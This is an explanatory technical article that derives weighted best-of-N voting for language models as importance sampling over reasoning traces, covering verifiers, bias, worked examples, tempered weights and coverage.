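# Weighted best-of-N sampling as a Monte Carlo sum over reasoning traces

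## The reasoning trace as a hidden variable

Weighted best-of-N sampling is a method for getting a more reliable answer from a language model. The model solves the same problem N times, a second program (the verifier) estimates how likely each solution is to be correct, and the method picks the answer whose solutions have the largest total of these estimates. This can be read as a voting rule or as a statistical estimate, and the second reading explains more about when the method should work. A model can reach the same answer through an enormous number of different written solutions. Its overall support for that answer is a sum over all of them, and the N solutions are a random sample used to estimate that sum.

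### Why one question gets several answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any text, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a large language model by this task. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on through the last token.

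The temperature T controls how random the draw is. The program divides the model's raw score for each token by T before it turns the scores into probabilities, as defined in the University of Washington lecture slides *Large Language Models*. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the more likely tokens, and at zero the program always takes the most likely one.

Models do much better on problems that need several steps when they write out some working before the answer. This working is the reasoning trace, z, also called a chain of thought, a rationale or a reasoning path. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell et al., 2025) gives an example. The expression (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x equals 1 wherever it is defined, but GPT-4o and Claude never got it right at x = π when they had to answer immediately. When told to work step by step, a model can factor, cancel and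 arrive at 1.

Each token is drawn at random and depends on the tokens before it, so two runs on the same question soon diverge. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a school problem about selling leftover eggs at $2 each. Of three sampled traces, two do the subtraction in different ways and reach $18, while the third makes a mistake and reaches a different answer.

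Ordinary servers can return different completions for the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the company requested 1,000 completions at temperature zero for a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The cause was server load, which changes how many requests the server processes in a batch. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and this changes the rounding errors. After Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 texts were identical. This kind of variation is useless for estimation because its distribution is unknown,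 whereas deliberate sampling draws from a known distribution.

### The answer marginal

Let x be the question and a the final answer. Write p(z|x) for the probability that the unmodified model writes trace z in response to x; this is the prior over traces. Write p(a|x,z) for the probability that it then gives answer a. The total probability of a, over every trace that could lead to it, is

m(a|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(a|x,z)

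and this is the answer marginal. Suppose that a model had only four possible traces for the egg problem, with probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and that the first ended in $14, the next two in $18 and the last in $26. The most probable single trace ends in $14, but the marginal of $18 is 0.45 and that of $14 only 0.40. Asking for the likeliest trace and asking for the likeliest answer are different questions.

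The factor p(a|x,z) is usually 0 or 1, because a complete trace ends with something like "The answer is $18". Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) therefore allow only these two values in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, arguing that a good rationale should leave no doubt about its conclusion. The marginal is then the total probability of all traces that end in a.

Statisticians call z a latent, or hidden, variable. Although a sampled trace is visible, z is latent in the sense that it influences the answer but isn't itself what we want to know, so we sum over it. The quantity m(a|x) is different from the probability that the same model would give to a if it had to answer without a trace. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for the two quantities, and the example from Xiang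 and colleagues shows how much they can differ.

Some authors, including Xiang and colleagues, write an integral instead of a sum. Strictly it is a sum, because traces are strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary and so can be listed. The integral is harmless as notation, and for some models it is correct. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning*, use a hidden vector of real numbers to guide text generation. Because this hidden variable is continuous, removing it requires an integral.

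Nobody can compute the sum for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, strings of exactly 1,000 tokens. Both the vocabulary and the length are now modest. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the reasoning version of xAI's Grok-4.20 averaged 8,450 tokens per response on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Combining these two figures, though they come from different systems, gives about 10^44,794 strings.

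Adding up only the few hundred most probable traces would not work either. Nearly all of the possible strings are gibberish with almost no probability, but the total is still spread over far more than a few hundred traces. If the model gives each token it writes a probability of 0.9 on (geometric) average, which is fairly confident, a trace of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 2 × 10^−46. It would take more than 10^45 such traces to account for half the total.

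The sum over traces also lacks the algebraic shortcut available for some older models. In a hidden Markov model, what comes next depends only on the current state, so a program can combine all the histories that lead to that state into one number. A language model conditions on every earlier token, so distinct histories can't be merged this way. The sum can remain intractable even when the traces are restricted, as in *Thinking Without Words* (2026), where the model reasons in a special set of reserved tokens, up to a maximum length.

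### Estimating the sum from samples

Monte Carlo estimation replaces such a sum by an average over random draws. The marginal is the average value of p(a|x,z) when z comes from p(z|x), and the model is a machine for drawing z from p(z|x). So one samples N traces, reads off the N answers, and takes the share that equal a:

m̂(a|x) = (number of samples ending in a) / N

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is m(a|x). *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives its variance as m(1 − m)/N, so the standard error, the typical size of the error, is √(m(1 − m)/N). For an answer with a marginal of 0.3 and 40 samples, the number that Wang and colleagues drew in their main experiments, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/40), or about 0.072. On average, 12 of the 40 traces would end in that answer,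 though 9 or 15 would not be surprising. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, here 160.

That formula doesn't depend on the number of possible strings, so 40 traces can give a useful estimate of a sum with 10^4,699 terms. The estimate is poor for rare answers. If m is 0.01, then 40 samples miss the answer two times in three, and a single appearance puts the estimate at 0.025, which is 2.5 times the true value. This may not matter for choosing a winner, because with enough samples the most frequent answer is the one with the largest marginal. The counts of the different answers jointly follow a multinomial distribution, which is the starting point of the proofs in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025).

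Sampling already weights traces by probability, because more probable traces turn up more often. Multiplying each vote by p(z|x) therefore counts the probability twice, and the result estimates a sum of squared probabilities, which is of no particular interest. Wang and colleagues tested this weighting with Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Counting votes equally got 74.4% of the problems right, while weighting them by raw probability got 59.9%. When they normalized the probabilities for length, accuracy returned to 74.1%, apparently because the normalized probabilities were so similar that the votes were nearly equal again.

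In these experiments, Wang and colleagues sampled from PaLM at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the 40 most likely tokens at each position, so their shares estimate the marginal under that altered sampler. Estimating m(a|x) itself requires a temperature of 1 and no truncation.

### How the latent-variable view developed

Wang and colleagues interpreted the vote as a marginal in the original paper on voting. They called their procedure "sample-and-marginalize", introduced the reasoning path as an additional latent variable, and removed it by taking a majority vote over the answers. They gave this only a few lines and mainly argued, informally, that correct reasoning, even when varied, tends to agree on its conclusion more than faulty reasoning does. That is an empirical guess about models, and the marginal does not depend on it.

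Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) made this formula central to *Language Model Cascades*. They proposed treating any arrangement of prompts and models as a probabilistic program whose variables are strings, and wrote the distribution over answers as a sum over "thoughts". They noted that, until then, people had mostly approximated the sum by finding one highly probable thought. In the four-trace example above, that approximation gives $14. They wrote a position paper with one preliminary experiment, on the game of twenty questions, and identified efficient inference as the core technical difficulty.

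A year later, Phan and colleagues used the marginal as a training objective. Given questions with known answers but no worked solutions, they tuned a model's prompt to raise log m(a|x) for the correct a, averaging over traces during training as well as at test time. The gradient requires traces drawn from those that lead to the correct answer. Their algorithm, TRICE, therefore keeps one such trace in memory for each question and replaces it whenever a new sample is also correct. They had first tried importance weights, with poor results. On GSM8K, with a vote over 40 samples, TRICE reached between 81.5% and 86.6%, depending on the variant and the examples it started from. STaR, an earlier method that also learns from successful traces, reached 60.1%. A simpler scheme, which draws several new traces each time and learns from the successful ones, reached 87.0%. The evidence from this benchmark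 therefore supports the objective more than the particular algorithm.

By 2024 the notation was commonly used to discuss OpenAI's o1, the first widely known model to write long traces before answering. In *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a talk on how o1 might work, Rush and Ritter started from the marginal as an expectation over z and used the same notation to describe majority voting, best-of-N, step-level rewards and tree search.

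Xiang and colleagues then added a second layer in January 2025. They argue that a published solution is a poor record of how anyone found it. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose solution takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge, but which only a handful of more than 600 contestants solved. Those who solved it experimented with the geometry first, and none of that appears in the solution. Xiang and colleagues therefore posit a further set of latent thoughts behind the written steps, the "Meta Chain-of-Thought", and write a second integral over those. Both integrals describe the process that generated human solutions, whereas m(a|x) describes what one model does. The two correspond if a model learns to write down its exploration, including false starts, because the extra thoughts are then part of z. As evidence that o1 does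 this, Xiang and colleagues observe that its outputs were about as long as human solutions on easy problems and far longer on hard ones. This is suggestive, but length alone doesn't show what the additional tokens are for.

More recent work uses the latent-variable view largely for training, and repeatedly encounters one limitation of the prior. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) notes that traces sampled from p(z|x) may fail to reach the right answer when the question is too hard for the model. During training, one can address this by sampling traces conditioned on the answer, but at test time the answer is unknown.

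### Verifiers

More samples only bring the shares closer to the marginal. Zhou and colleagues separate the two sources of error. If an answer's estimated share is scored against 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the expected squared error is m(1 − m)/N plus (m − 1)² for the correct answer, or plus m² for a wrong one, where m is the answer's marginal and N is the number of samples. For a correct answer with a marginal of 0.3 and 40 samples, the first part is 0.005 and the second is 0.49, so sampling contributes about 1% of the total. The rest comes from the model's distribution over answers. If a wrong answer has a marginal of 0.5, taking a thousand samples will only bring its estimated share closer to 0.5. Any improvement beyond this has to come from information about which traces are correct, which a verifier is meant to supply.

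An outcome verifier is a learned model that gives a finished solution a single score; Cobbe and colleagues trained one on GSM8K in 2021. A process reward model scores every step. Xiang and colleagues describe its score as the probability that the solution so far will lead to a correct answer, which is different from whether the latest step is correct. Kim and colleagues object that process reward models trained only on final answers can reward an incorrect step that happens to be useful. A model that judges answers well may not be good at finding faulty steps, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls for testing the two skills separately.

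A generative verifier writes a critique before it gives a verdict. Dohan and colleagues had already suggested using the probability that a verifier would write a particular sentence, such as "The reasoning and solution are correct," as a score. Critiques can describe faults that aren't there. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical reasoning system, has a second verifier to penalise these invented faults. One language model can also fill more than one of these roles. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a method that chose among complete solutions raised accuracy on AIME problems by 18.5 points. The same method raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 49.8% to 54.3% when it chose among nine candidate actions at each step.

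Exact checkers apply fixed rules. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses string comparison for some question sets, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions for others, and test cases for code, all of which must pass. (Terminology varies between papers, and *OPV* (2025) reserves "outcome-based" for verifiers that compare the final answer with a known one.) The comparisons require the right answer in advance, and with that answer there is no need for a vote. Rush and Ritter therefore assume such a checker only during training, where its results on sampled solutions can be used to train a learned verifier for later use. Unit tests are an exception because they can be written for a programming problem that nobody has solved yet, although a program can pass every test and still fail on an input they don't cover. For a new mathematics problem with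 no answer key, usually only a learned score is available, and that score is an estimate.

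## Weighting sampled traces by estimated correctness

Majority voting uses N sampled traces to estimate how often the model arrives at each answer. With a verifier, the same traces can be used for a more useful estimate of how often correct traces end in each answer. Each trace is weighted by its estimated correctness instead of counting as one vote. The justification for this weighting, and the conditions it requires, come from importance sampling.

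### The correctness posterior

Let c = 1 if a trace is correct and c = 0 if it isn't. The correctness weight V(z) is the verifier's estimate of Pr(c = 1 | x, z), the probability that trace z is correct given the question x and the full text of the trace. "Correct" can mean that the final answer is right, or that every step is right as well. The mathematics is the same under either definition, as long as V and c use the same one. The definitions differ in practice because a trace can reach the right answer through a faulty step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people check the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems. When a model fine-tuned on worked solutions answered by majority vote, about 11% of its correct answers came with at least one faulty step.

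Suppose that the model writes a single trace. By the product rule, the probability that it writes z and that z is correct is

Pr(z, c = 1 | x) = p(z|x) Pr(c = 1 | x, z) ≈ p(z|x) V(z)

and the last step is exact if the verifier's estimate is. Over all traces these products add up to

Z = Σ_z p(z|x) V(z)

which is the estimated probability that one sampled trace is correct. Dividing by Z makes the products sum to one and gives the correctness posterior:

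p(z | x, c = 1) = p(z|x) V(z) / Z

This weighting is Bayes' rule, with the model's distribution over traces as the prior and the verifier's score as the likelihood. A trace has a high posterior probability only if the model is fairly likely to generate it and the verifier gives it a fairly high score.

To get the support for an answer, add up the posterior over the traces that end in it. Write W(a) for the weighted mass of a, the sum of p(z|x) V(z) over those traces. The posterior share of a is then

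π(a|x) = W(a) / Z

If V(z) is the same for every trace, it cancels, and π(a|x) is the answer marginal m(a|x). If V(z) is 1 for every trace with the right answer and 0 for the others, π(a|x) is 1 for the right answer, and Z is the model's accuracy on a single attempt. This second distribution is the ideal sampling target in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024). A learned verifier falls between these extremes, so its posterior usually spreads over several answers.

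The share of answer a is the probability that a trace ends in a, given that the trace is correct, and it still depends on how often the model writes such traces. It isn't the probability that a is the right answer, so having the largest share doesn't by itself imply that an answer is the best choice.

### Why the score is the whole weight

An ordinary language model can't sample directly from the correctness posterior, because it generates traces according to p(z|x). Importance sampling corrects for this mismatch by drawing from an available distribution, the proposal, and weighting each draw by the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the proposal. If a trace is twice as likely under the target as under the proposal, each sample of it counts twice.

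Here the target is the posterior and the proposal is the prior. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, analyse this pairing for linear Bayesian problems with Gaussian noise, and mention that practitioners often use more sophisticated proposals. Its great convenience is that the ratio is simple:

[p(z|x) V(z) / Z] / p(z|x) = V(z) / Z

Because the prior cancels, a program can compute the weights without knowing the probability of any trace. The method therefore works with a service that returns only text.

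The constant Z is unknown, but it is the same for every trace. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes it:

π̂(a|x) = Σ_i V(z_i) 1[a_i = a] / Σ_i V(z_i)

Here i runs over the N samples, a_i is the answer at the end of trace z_i, and 1[a_i = a] is 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. This is a self-normalised importance sampling estimate. V only has to be correct up to a constant factor, so a verifier whose scores are all half of what they should be gives the same shares as a correct one.

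### The bias of the ratio

The numerator divided by N is an average of N independent terms, each with expected value W(a), so it is an unbiased estimate of W(a) for any N. Likewise, the denominator divided by N is an unbiased estimate of Z. Their ratio is still biased, because the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values.

The source of the bias is clearest when N = 1. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the estimate, so a single weight cancels from the numerator and denominator, and the estimate is 1 for whichever answer the trace reached. Its expected value for an answer a is m(a|x), the same as without a verifier. With a few samples, the estimate is still somewhat biased toward this unweighted marginal, but the bias shrinks as N grows.

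For large N, the standard approximation to the bias is

−(1/N) Σ_z p(z|x) (V(z)/Z)² (1[z ends in a] − π(a|x))

so doubling the number of samples halves it. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) gives bounds of order 1/N on both the bias and the mean squared error, for any function that stays within fixed limits, as the indicator 1[a_i = a] does. The squared bias is then of order 1/N² and the variance of order 1/N, so with many samples nearly all the error is random.

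The theory is harder when the weights have no upper limit. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024) study this case in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* and point out that even a small bias can matter when the estimate is used in a further calculation, such as a training gradient. V(z) never exceeds 1, which avoids the worst of these difficulties. The bias of the ratio also doesn't affect which answer is chosen, because every answer in a sample has the same denominator, so the answer with the largest total has the largest share.

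### The algorithm

Weighted voting on a question x takes six steps:

1. Sample N traces independently from the model, at temperature 1 and without truncation.
2. Read off the final answer of each trace, and drop any trace that has none.
3. Run the verifier on each remaining trace to get its weight V(z_i).
4. Group the traces whose answers are equivalent.
5. Add up the weights in each group, and divide by the sum of all the weights if the shares are needed.
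6. Return the answer whose group has the largest total.

Dropping unreadable traces is consistent with the derivation, since a trace without an answer can't be correct and should have a weight of 0. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) add two practical requirements: a fixed rule for ties and a fallback for when no trace has a readable answer.

Majority voting lacks only the third step, which can take little computation. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that reads a solution once and outputs a number. Scoring 32 solutions to an AIME problem took about 2% of the computation that a 32-billion-parameter model used to write them. A generative verifier took over 50% more computation than writing the solutions did.

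### A worked example

In an invented example, a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and A is correct. The model most often answers B. The verifier gives a score of 0.80 to every trace that ends in A and 0.20 to every trace that ends in C. Most traces that end in B score 0.28, but 2% of them contain a mistake that the verifier misses, and these score 0.99.

| Answer | Marginal m | Scores | Weighted mass W | Posterior share π |
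|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 56% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.28 (98% of traces), 0.99 (2%) | 0.147 | 34% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 9% |

An answer's weighted mass is its marginal probability times its average score. For B, the average score is 0.98 × 0.28 + 0.02 × 0.99, or about 0.294, and multiplying by its marginal of 0.5 gives a mass of 0.147. The three masses add up to Z = 0.427, and dividing each mass by Z gives that answer's share. With enough samples, majority voting selects B and weighted voting selects A.

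A calibrated verifier could give these scores, even though A is certainly right and scores only 0.80. Calibration is a property of scores over many questions. Of all traces that score 0.80, 80% should be correct, and the A traces on this question are among the correct ones. Similarly, 1% of traces that score 0.99 should be wrong, and some of those wrong traces are from this question.

In this example, B's marginal is 0.50/0.30, or 1.67, times A's, so A wins only if its traces' average score is more than 1.67 times that of B's traces. Here it is 2.7 times as high, which leaves some room for error in the scores. If the B traces had averaged 0.50 instead, B would have won despite its lower scores.

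With N = 1, the expected estimate of A's share is its marginal, 30%. With N = 2, it is 41%. With N = 40, it is about 0.7 percentage points below the true 56%, a minor bias compared with the standard error of nearly 9 points.

Even crude weights can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time. Majority voting needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than ten are enough if correct traces count twice as much as incorrect ones. For example, with nine samples and one competing answer, the right answer needs at least five traces to win an ordinary vote but only four with double weight, and at least four traces are correct 90% of the time. The illustration assumes that correct traces always get the larger weight, but real scores are less reliable.

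### Returning an answer or drawing a trace

The last step of the algorithm returns the answer with the largest total weight. This is easy to confuse with a different operation on the same weights, which picks one of the N traces at random, with probability V(z_i) / Σ_j V(z_j), and returns that trace. Deligiannidis and colleagues call this second operation sampling-importance-resampling and attribute it to 1988 work by the statistician Donald Rubin. As N grows, the distribution of the chosen trace approaches the correctness posterior.

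In the example, resampling returns A 56% of the time, B 34% and C 9%, and drawing more traces does not improve on that. Taking the largest total returns A in roughly nine out of ten samples of 40 traces and in nearly all samples of several hundred, so it is clearly the better way to answer a question in this example. Resampling is useful for getting typical correct traces, for instance as training data, or for deciding which unfinished traces to continue, which is how Feng and colleagues use it.

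Rejection sampling is another way to draw from the posterior. Because V(z) is at most 1, a program can accept each sampled trace with probability V(z) and discard it otherwise. The accepted traces follow the correctness posterior exactly, without the bias that resampling has at finite N. In the example, it would take 1/0.427, or about 2.3, traces on average to get one accepted. It would take many more on a question where the verifier gives nearly every trace a low score. Another method, independent Metropolis–Hastings, keeps a current trace and replaces it by each new one with probability V(new)/V(current), or with certainty if the new score is higher. Deligiannidis and colleagues conclude that, fairly generally, its final trace is closer to the target distribution than one obtained by resampling from the same number of draws.

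People often want to see reasoning along with the answer, so a program may have to choose a trace as well. Uesato and colleagues first chose the answer by its total weight, then showed the highest-scoring trace among those that reached it. Hariri and colleagues also recommend making the two decisions separately. In the example, the single highest-scoring trace may well be one of the B traces at 0.99, and picking it for its score would override the vote.

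### Raising the weights to a power

Weighting each trace by V(z)^α instead of V(z), where α ≥ 0, gives a family of rules that ranges from majority voting to reranking. The estimate's target becomes proportional to p(z|x) V(z)^α. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li et al., 2026) uses this family to control how strongly the verifier's scores count. At α = 0 every weight is 1 (taking 0^0 as 1), so the rule is majority voting. At α = 1 it is weighted voting. As α increases without limit, the highest score in the sample eventually outweighs all the others combined, and the rule becomes reranking. If several traces tie for the highest score, the answer is chosen by majority vote among them.

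Take a sample of 40 traces from the example, with 12 ending in A, 20 in B and 8 in C, and let one of the B traces score 0.99. About a third of all samples of this size contain at least one such trace. The totals change with α as follows:

| α | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 20.00 | 8.00 | B |
| 1 | 9.60 | 6.31 | 1.60 | A |
| 5 | 3.93 | 0.98 | 0.00 | A |
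| 20 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.00 | B |

At α = 0, B wins because of its 19 ordinary traces, and at α = 20 it wins because of the one trace that the verifier mistakenly scored highly. A wins for α between about 0.5 and 11.7. The upper limit depends on the sample. In an unlimited sample, there would be 30 A traces for each B trace scored 0.99, and B would win again only once α exceeded about 16. The limiting cases therefore hold for a fixed set of traces, since a larger set generally needs a larger α before one trace can dominate it.

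Only α = 1 gives the distribution of traces conditioned on correctness. For any other value, Fadeeva and colleagues describe the target as a tempered analogue of that posterior. Other values can still be useful because a real verifier's scores may be too moderate or too extreme. Fadeeva and colleagues' own decoder, which applies the scores while generating a trace, had its best average accuracy at α = 10.

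Several other rules interpolate in a similar way. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* scores each trace by the model's own rating of it and uses a temperature to control how much the scores affect the weights. At an infinite temperature, the weights are equal and the result is a majority vote. Hariri and colleagues resample instead, drawing one trace with probability proportional to exp(αj), where j is the trace's score. If j is the logarithm of V, then exp(αj) equals V^α.

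Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, don't weight traces by the size of their scores. Their score, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the trace. It requires no separate verifier, but it isn't a probability, and they warn that sums of such scores are sensitive to scaling. The example above has a similar problem. Adding 1 to every score leaves the traces in the same order but changes the totals to 21.6 for A and 26.3 for B, so B wins.

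Kang and colleagues rank the N traces and give the trace ranked r a vote of (N − r + 1)^p. With p = 0 this is majority voting, and as p increases without limit, the method selects the top-ranked trace's answer. In the sample of 40 with p = 1, A gets 402 votes, B 382 and C 36. A still wins, but by a much smaller margin than when the scores are used as weights, because ranks discard the large gap between 0.80 and 0.28. Ranks are safer when the scores have no meaningful scale, but when the scores are reasonable probabilities, ranking discards information that the derivation needs.

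### Early weighted decoding

Weighted voting came into use for practical reasons, before anyone had much need to derive it. In June 2022, Li, Lin and colleagues proposed a "voting verifier" in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. It scores each answer by summing the verifier's probabilities for the traces that reach it. They argued that a majority vote fails when most traces are flawed and a minority are sound, and that a verifier might tell the two apart. To build the verifier, they fine-tuned a small language model on traces sampled from only 1,000 questions per task, labelling a trace positive if it reached the known answer.

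Each test question had 100 sampled traces, 20 from each of five prompts. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on GSM8K, majority voting got 80.0% of the problems right. Choosing the trace with the highest verifier score got 65.9%, but summing the scores for each answer got 82.3%. The scores were evidently unreliable for individual traces but still informative when many were pooled. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, voting got 43.8%, while the highest score and the summed scores both got 95.9%. The improvement over voting there came from the verifier's scores, and pooling them added nothing.

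Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, adopted the rule that November under the name "RM-weighted decoding" (RM for reward model). They drew 96 traces per problem at a temperature of 1. On GSM8K, their fine-tuned model had a final-answer error of 22.3% with majority voting and 14.8% with weights from an outcome verifier. The weighted sum reduced the error by only about one percentage point compared with taking the highest-scoring trace, so most of the gain in this experiment came from having a verifier rather than from the rule for combining its scores.

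The statistical interpretation came later, when Feng and colleagues argued in 2024 that existing verification methods were in essence performing importance sampling. They compared the two kinds of vote with unlimited samples, where an answer's vote share converges to its marginal probability and its weighted total divided by N converges to W(a). The score appears in W(a) exactly where an importance weight would. They used this comparison mainly as a diagnosis, since importance sampling is inefficient when the proposal is far from the target, and then proposed a method that intervenes earlier.

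In 2026, Fadeeva and colleagues stated the result in the form derived above. With a calibrated verifier, the prior times the score is the joint probability of a trace and its correctness, and weighted self-consistency is importance sampling for the answer marginal under the resulting posterior. They cite Kang and colleagues for the voting method, which is a slightly awkward fit because a vote based on rank isn't an estimate of the probability of being correct. The argument applies more directly to the two 2022 rules, which add up estimated probabilities.

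### What the approximation assumes

The estimate approaches the share it is meant to measure under four conditions:

- Some of the N samples reach correct traces.
- The weights are calibrated.
- The samples really come from the prior p(z|x).
- A program can tell which answers are the same.

Importance sampling formally requires that the proposal can produce anything the target can. That holds here because the posterior is the prior multiplied by a number, so a trace with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability. In practice, correct traces must also be likely enough to appear in the sample. If the model writes a correct trace once in ten thousand attempts, 40 samples will almost certainly contain none, and the weights can only redistribute support among wrong answers.

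Miscalibration biases the choice of answer when the scores are too high for some answers relative to others on the same question. Other calibration errors can be harmless, such as a constant factor shared by all the scores, which cancels.

Matching answers often takes more than comparing strings. GSM8K answers are all integers, so Uesato and colleagues could match them that way, but they acknowledged that relying on such comparisons makes the method less general than reranking, which doesn't compare answers. In the example, suppose that half of the A traces write the answer as 1/2 and half as 0.5, and the program treats these as different. Each group then has a weighted mass of 0.120, and B wins with 0.147. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, consider this kind of splitting and the opposite error, in which a program merges wrong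 answers with the right one. They found that majority voting and weighted voting both deteriorate markedly as the matching gets worse.

People break the condition on the sampler more often than the others, usually on purpose. Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and from several prompts, so their traces didn't come from p(z|x) for any single prompt. If the altered sampler draws from q(z|x), the correct weight is V(z) p(z|x)/q(z|x), and the prior no longer cancels. As Hariri and colleagues observe, truncation or adaptive search can make the ratio p(z|x)/q(z|x) impossible to evaluate, and any weights that replace it are heuristic. *HyPER* (2026), which prunes and branches its traces during generation, replaces the ratio with a function of each trace's length and confidence. One can also omit the ratio and accept a different target, with q in place of the prior. The estimate is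 then valid for the altered sampler, and its usefulness depends on whether that sampler produces better traces.

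## Which traces to draw, and how many

A verifier can't help if no sampled trace reaches the right answer, so both the number of traces and the distribution they come from matter.

### Coverage

Suppose that a fraction p of a model's traces for some question reach the correct answer. A single trace misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent traces all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The coverage, also called pass@N, is the chance that at least one of them reaches it:

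coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each trace has probability p = 0.01 of being correct, 100 traces give 63% coverage, and it takes 299 to reach 95%. When Np is well below 1, coverage is roughly Np, so eight traces include a correct one only about 8% of the time. On average, it takes 1/p draws to get the first correct trace.

Coverage is an upper limit on the accuracy of weighted voting, majority voting and reranking. With a weak verifier the limit is loose, since a correct trace that appears once among 100 may still lose to the other 99.

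The formula applies to one question at a time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that using a benchmark's average accuracy as p overstates its coverage whenever the questions differ in difficulty. For example, if p is 0.1 for every question, 50 traces give a coverage of 99.5%. If p is 0.199 for half of the questions and 0.001 for the rest, the average is still 0.1, but coverage is only 52%, because the model solves nearly all of the easier half at least once but only about 5% of the harder half.

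Hard questions also change the shape of the curve. On a single question, doubling N squares the chance that every sample is wrong. But if p, the chance that one sample is correct, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark, the share of unsolved questions is 1/(N + 1), so doubling N only about halves it. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a power law of this kind for any benchmark where the density of questions follows a power of p near zero. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that at very large N, coverage is the fraction of questions with any chance of success. A question that the model gets right once in 100,000 attempts then counts as much as one it nearly always solves.

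*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reanalyses the 10,000 traces per problem that Brown and colleagues released in 2024. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a success rate above 20% on all but one of 127 GSM8K problems. For each of those 126 problems, 16 traces include a correct one at least 97% of the time. The remaining problem had 13 correct traces in 10,000, or about one in 770. On 140 competitive programming problems from CodeContests, the same model produced at least one correct trace for about 29% of problems with 1,000 traces and 38% with 10,000, which left 87 unsolved.

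A few traces per problem aren't enough to predict such a curve reliably. Singh and Singh prove that counts of correct traces among n per problem determine average coverage up to n traces but generally not beyond, even with an unlimited number of problems. For the 70B model on MATH, a set of competition problems, they calculated that data from 16 traces per problem would fit failure rates at 1,000 traces that differ by a factor of up to 2,612. Any single forecast in that range depends on an assumption about how many problems are very hard, and testing that assumption takes more traces per problem.

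### How many samples importance sampling needs

Coverage depends only on whether a correct trace appears. Whether the weighted shares are accurate depends on how far the target distribution is from the proposal. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ_z target(z) log [target(z) / proposal(z)]

This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, over traces drawn from the target. It is zero when the distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

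Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that one needs about exp(KL) samples. If the log-ratio is close to its average for most traces from the target, a sample well above this size gives an accurate estimate and a sample well below it usually doesn't. They prove a similar result for the self-normalised estimate, the share that weighted voting computes. In their example of too small a sample, the traces with most of the target's probability never appear, and the estimate assigns all the support to the others. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that exp(KL) alone is a simplification, because the full theorem also has a term for how much the log-ratio varies.

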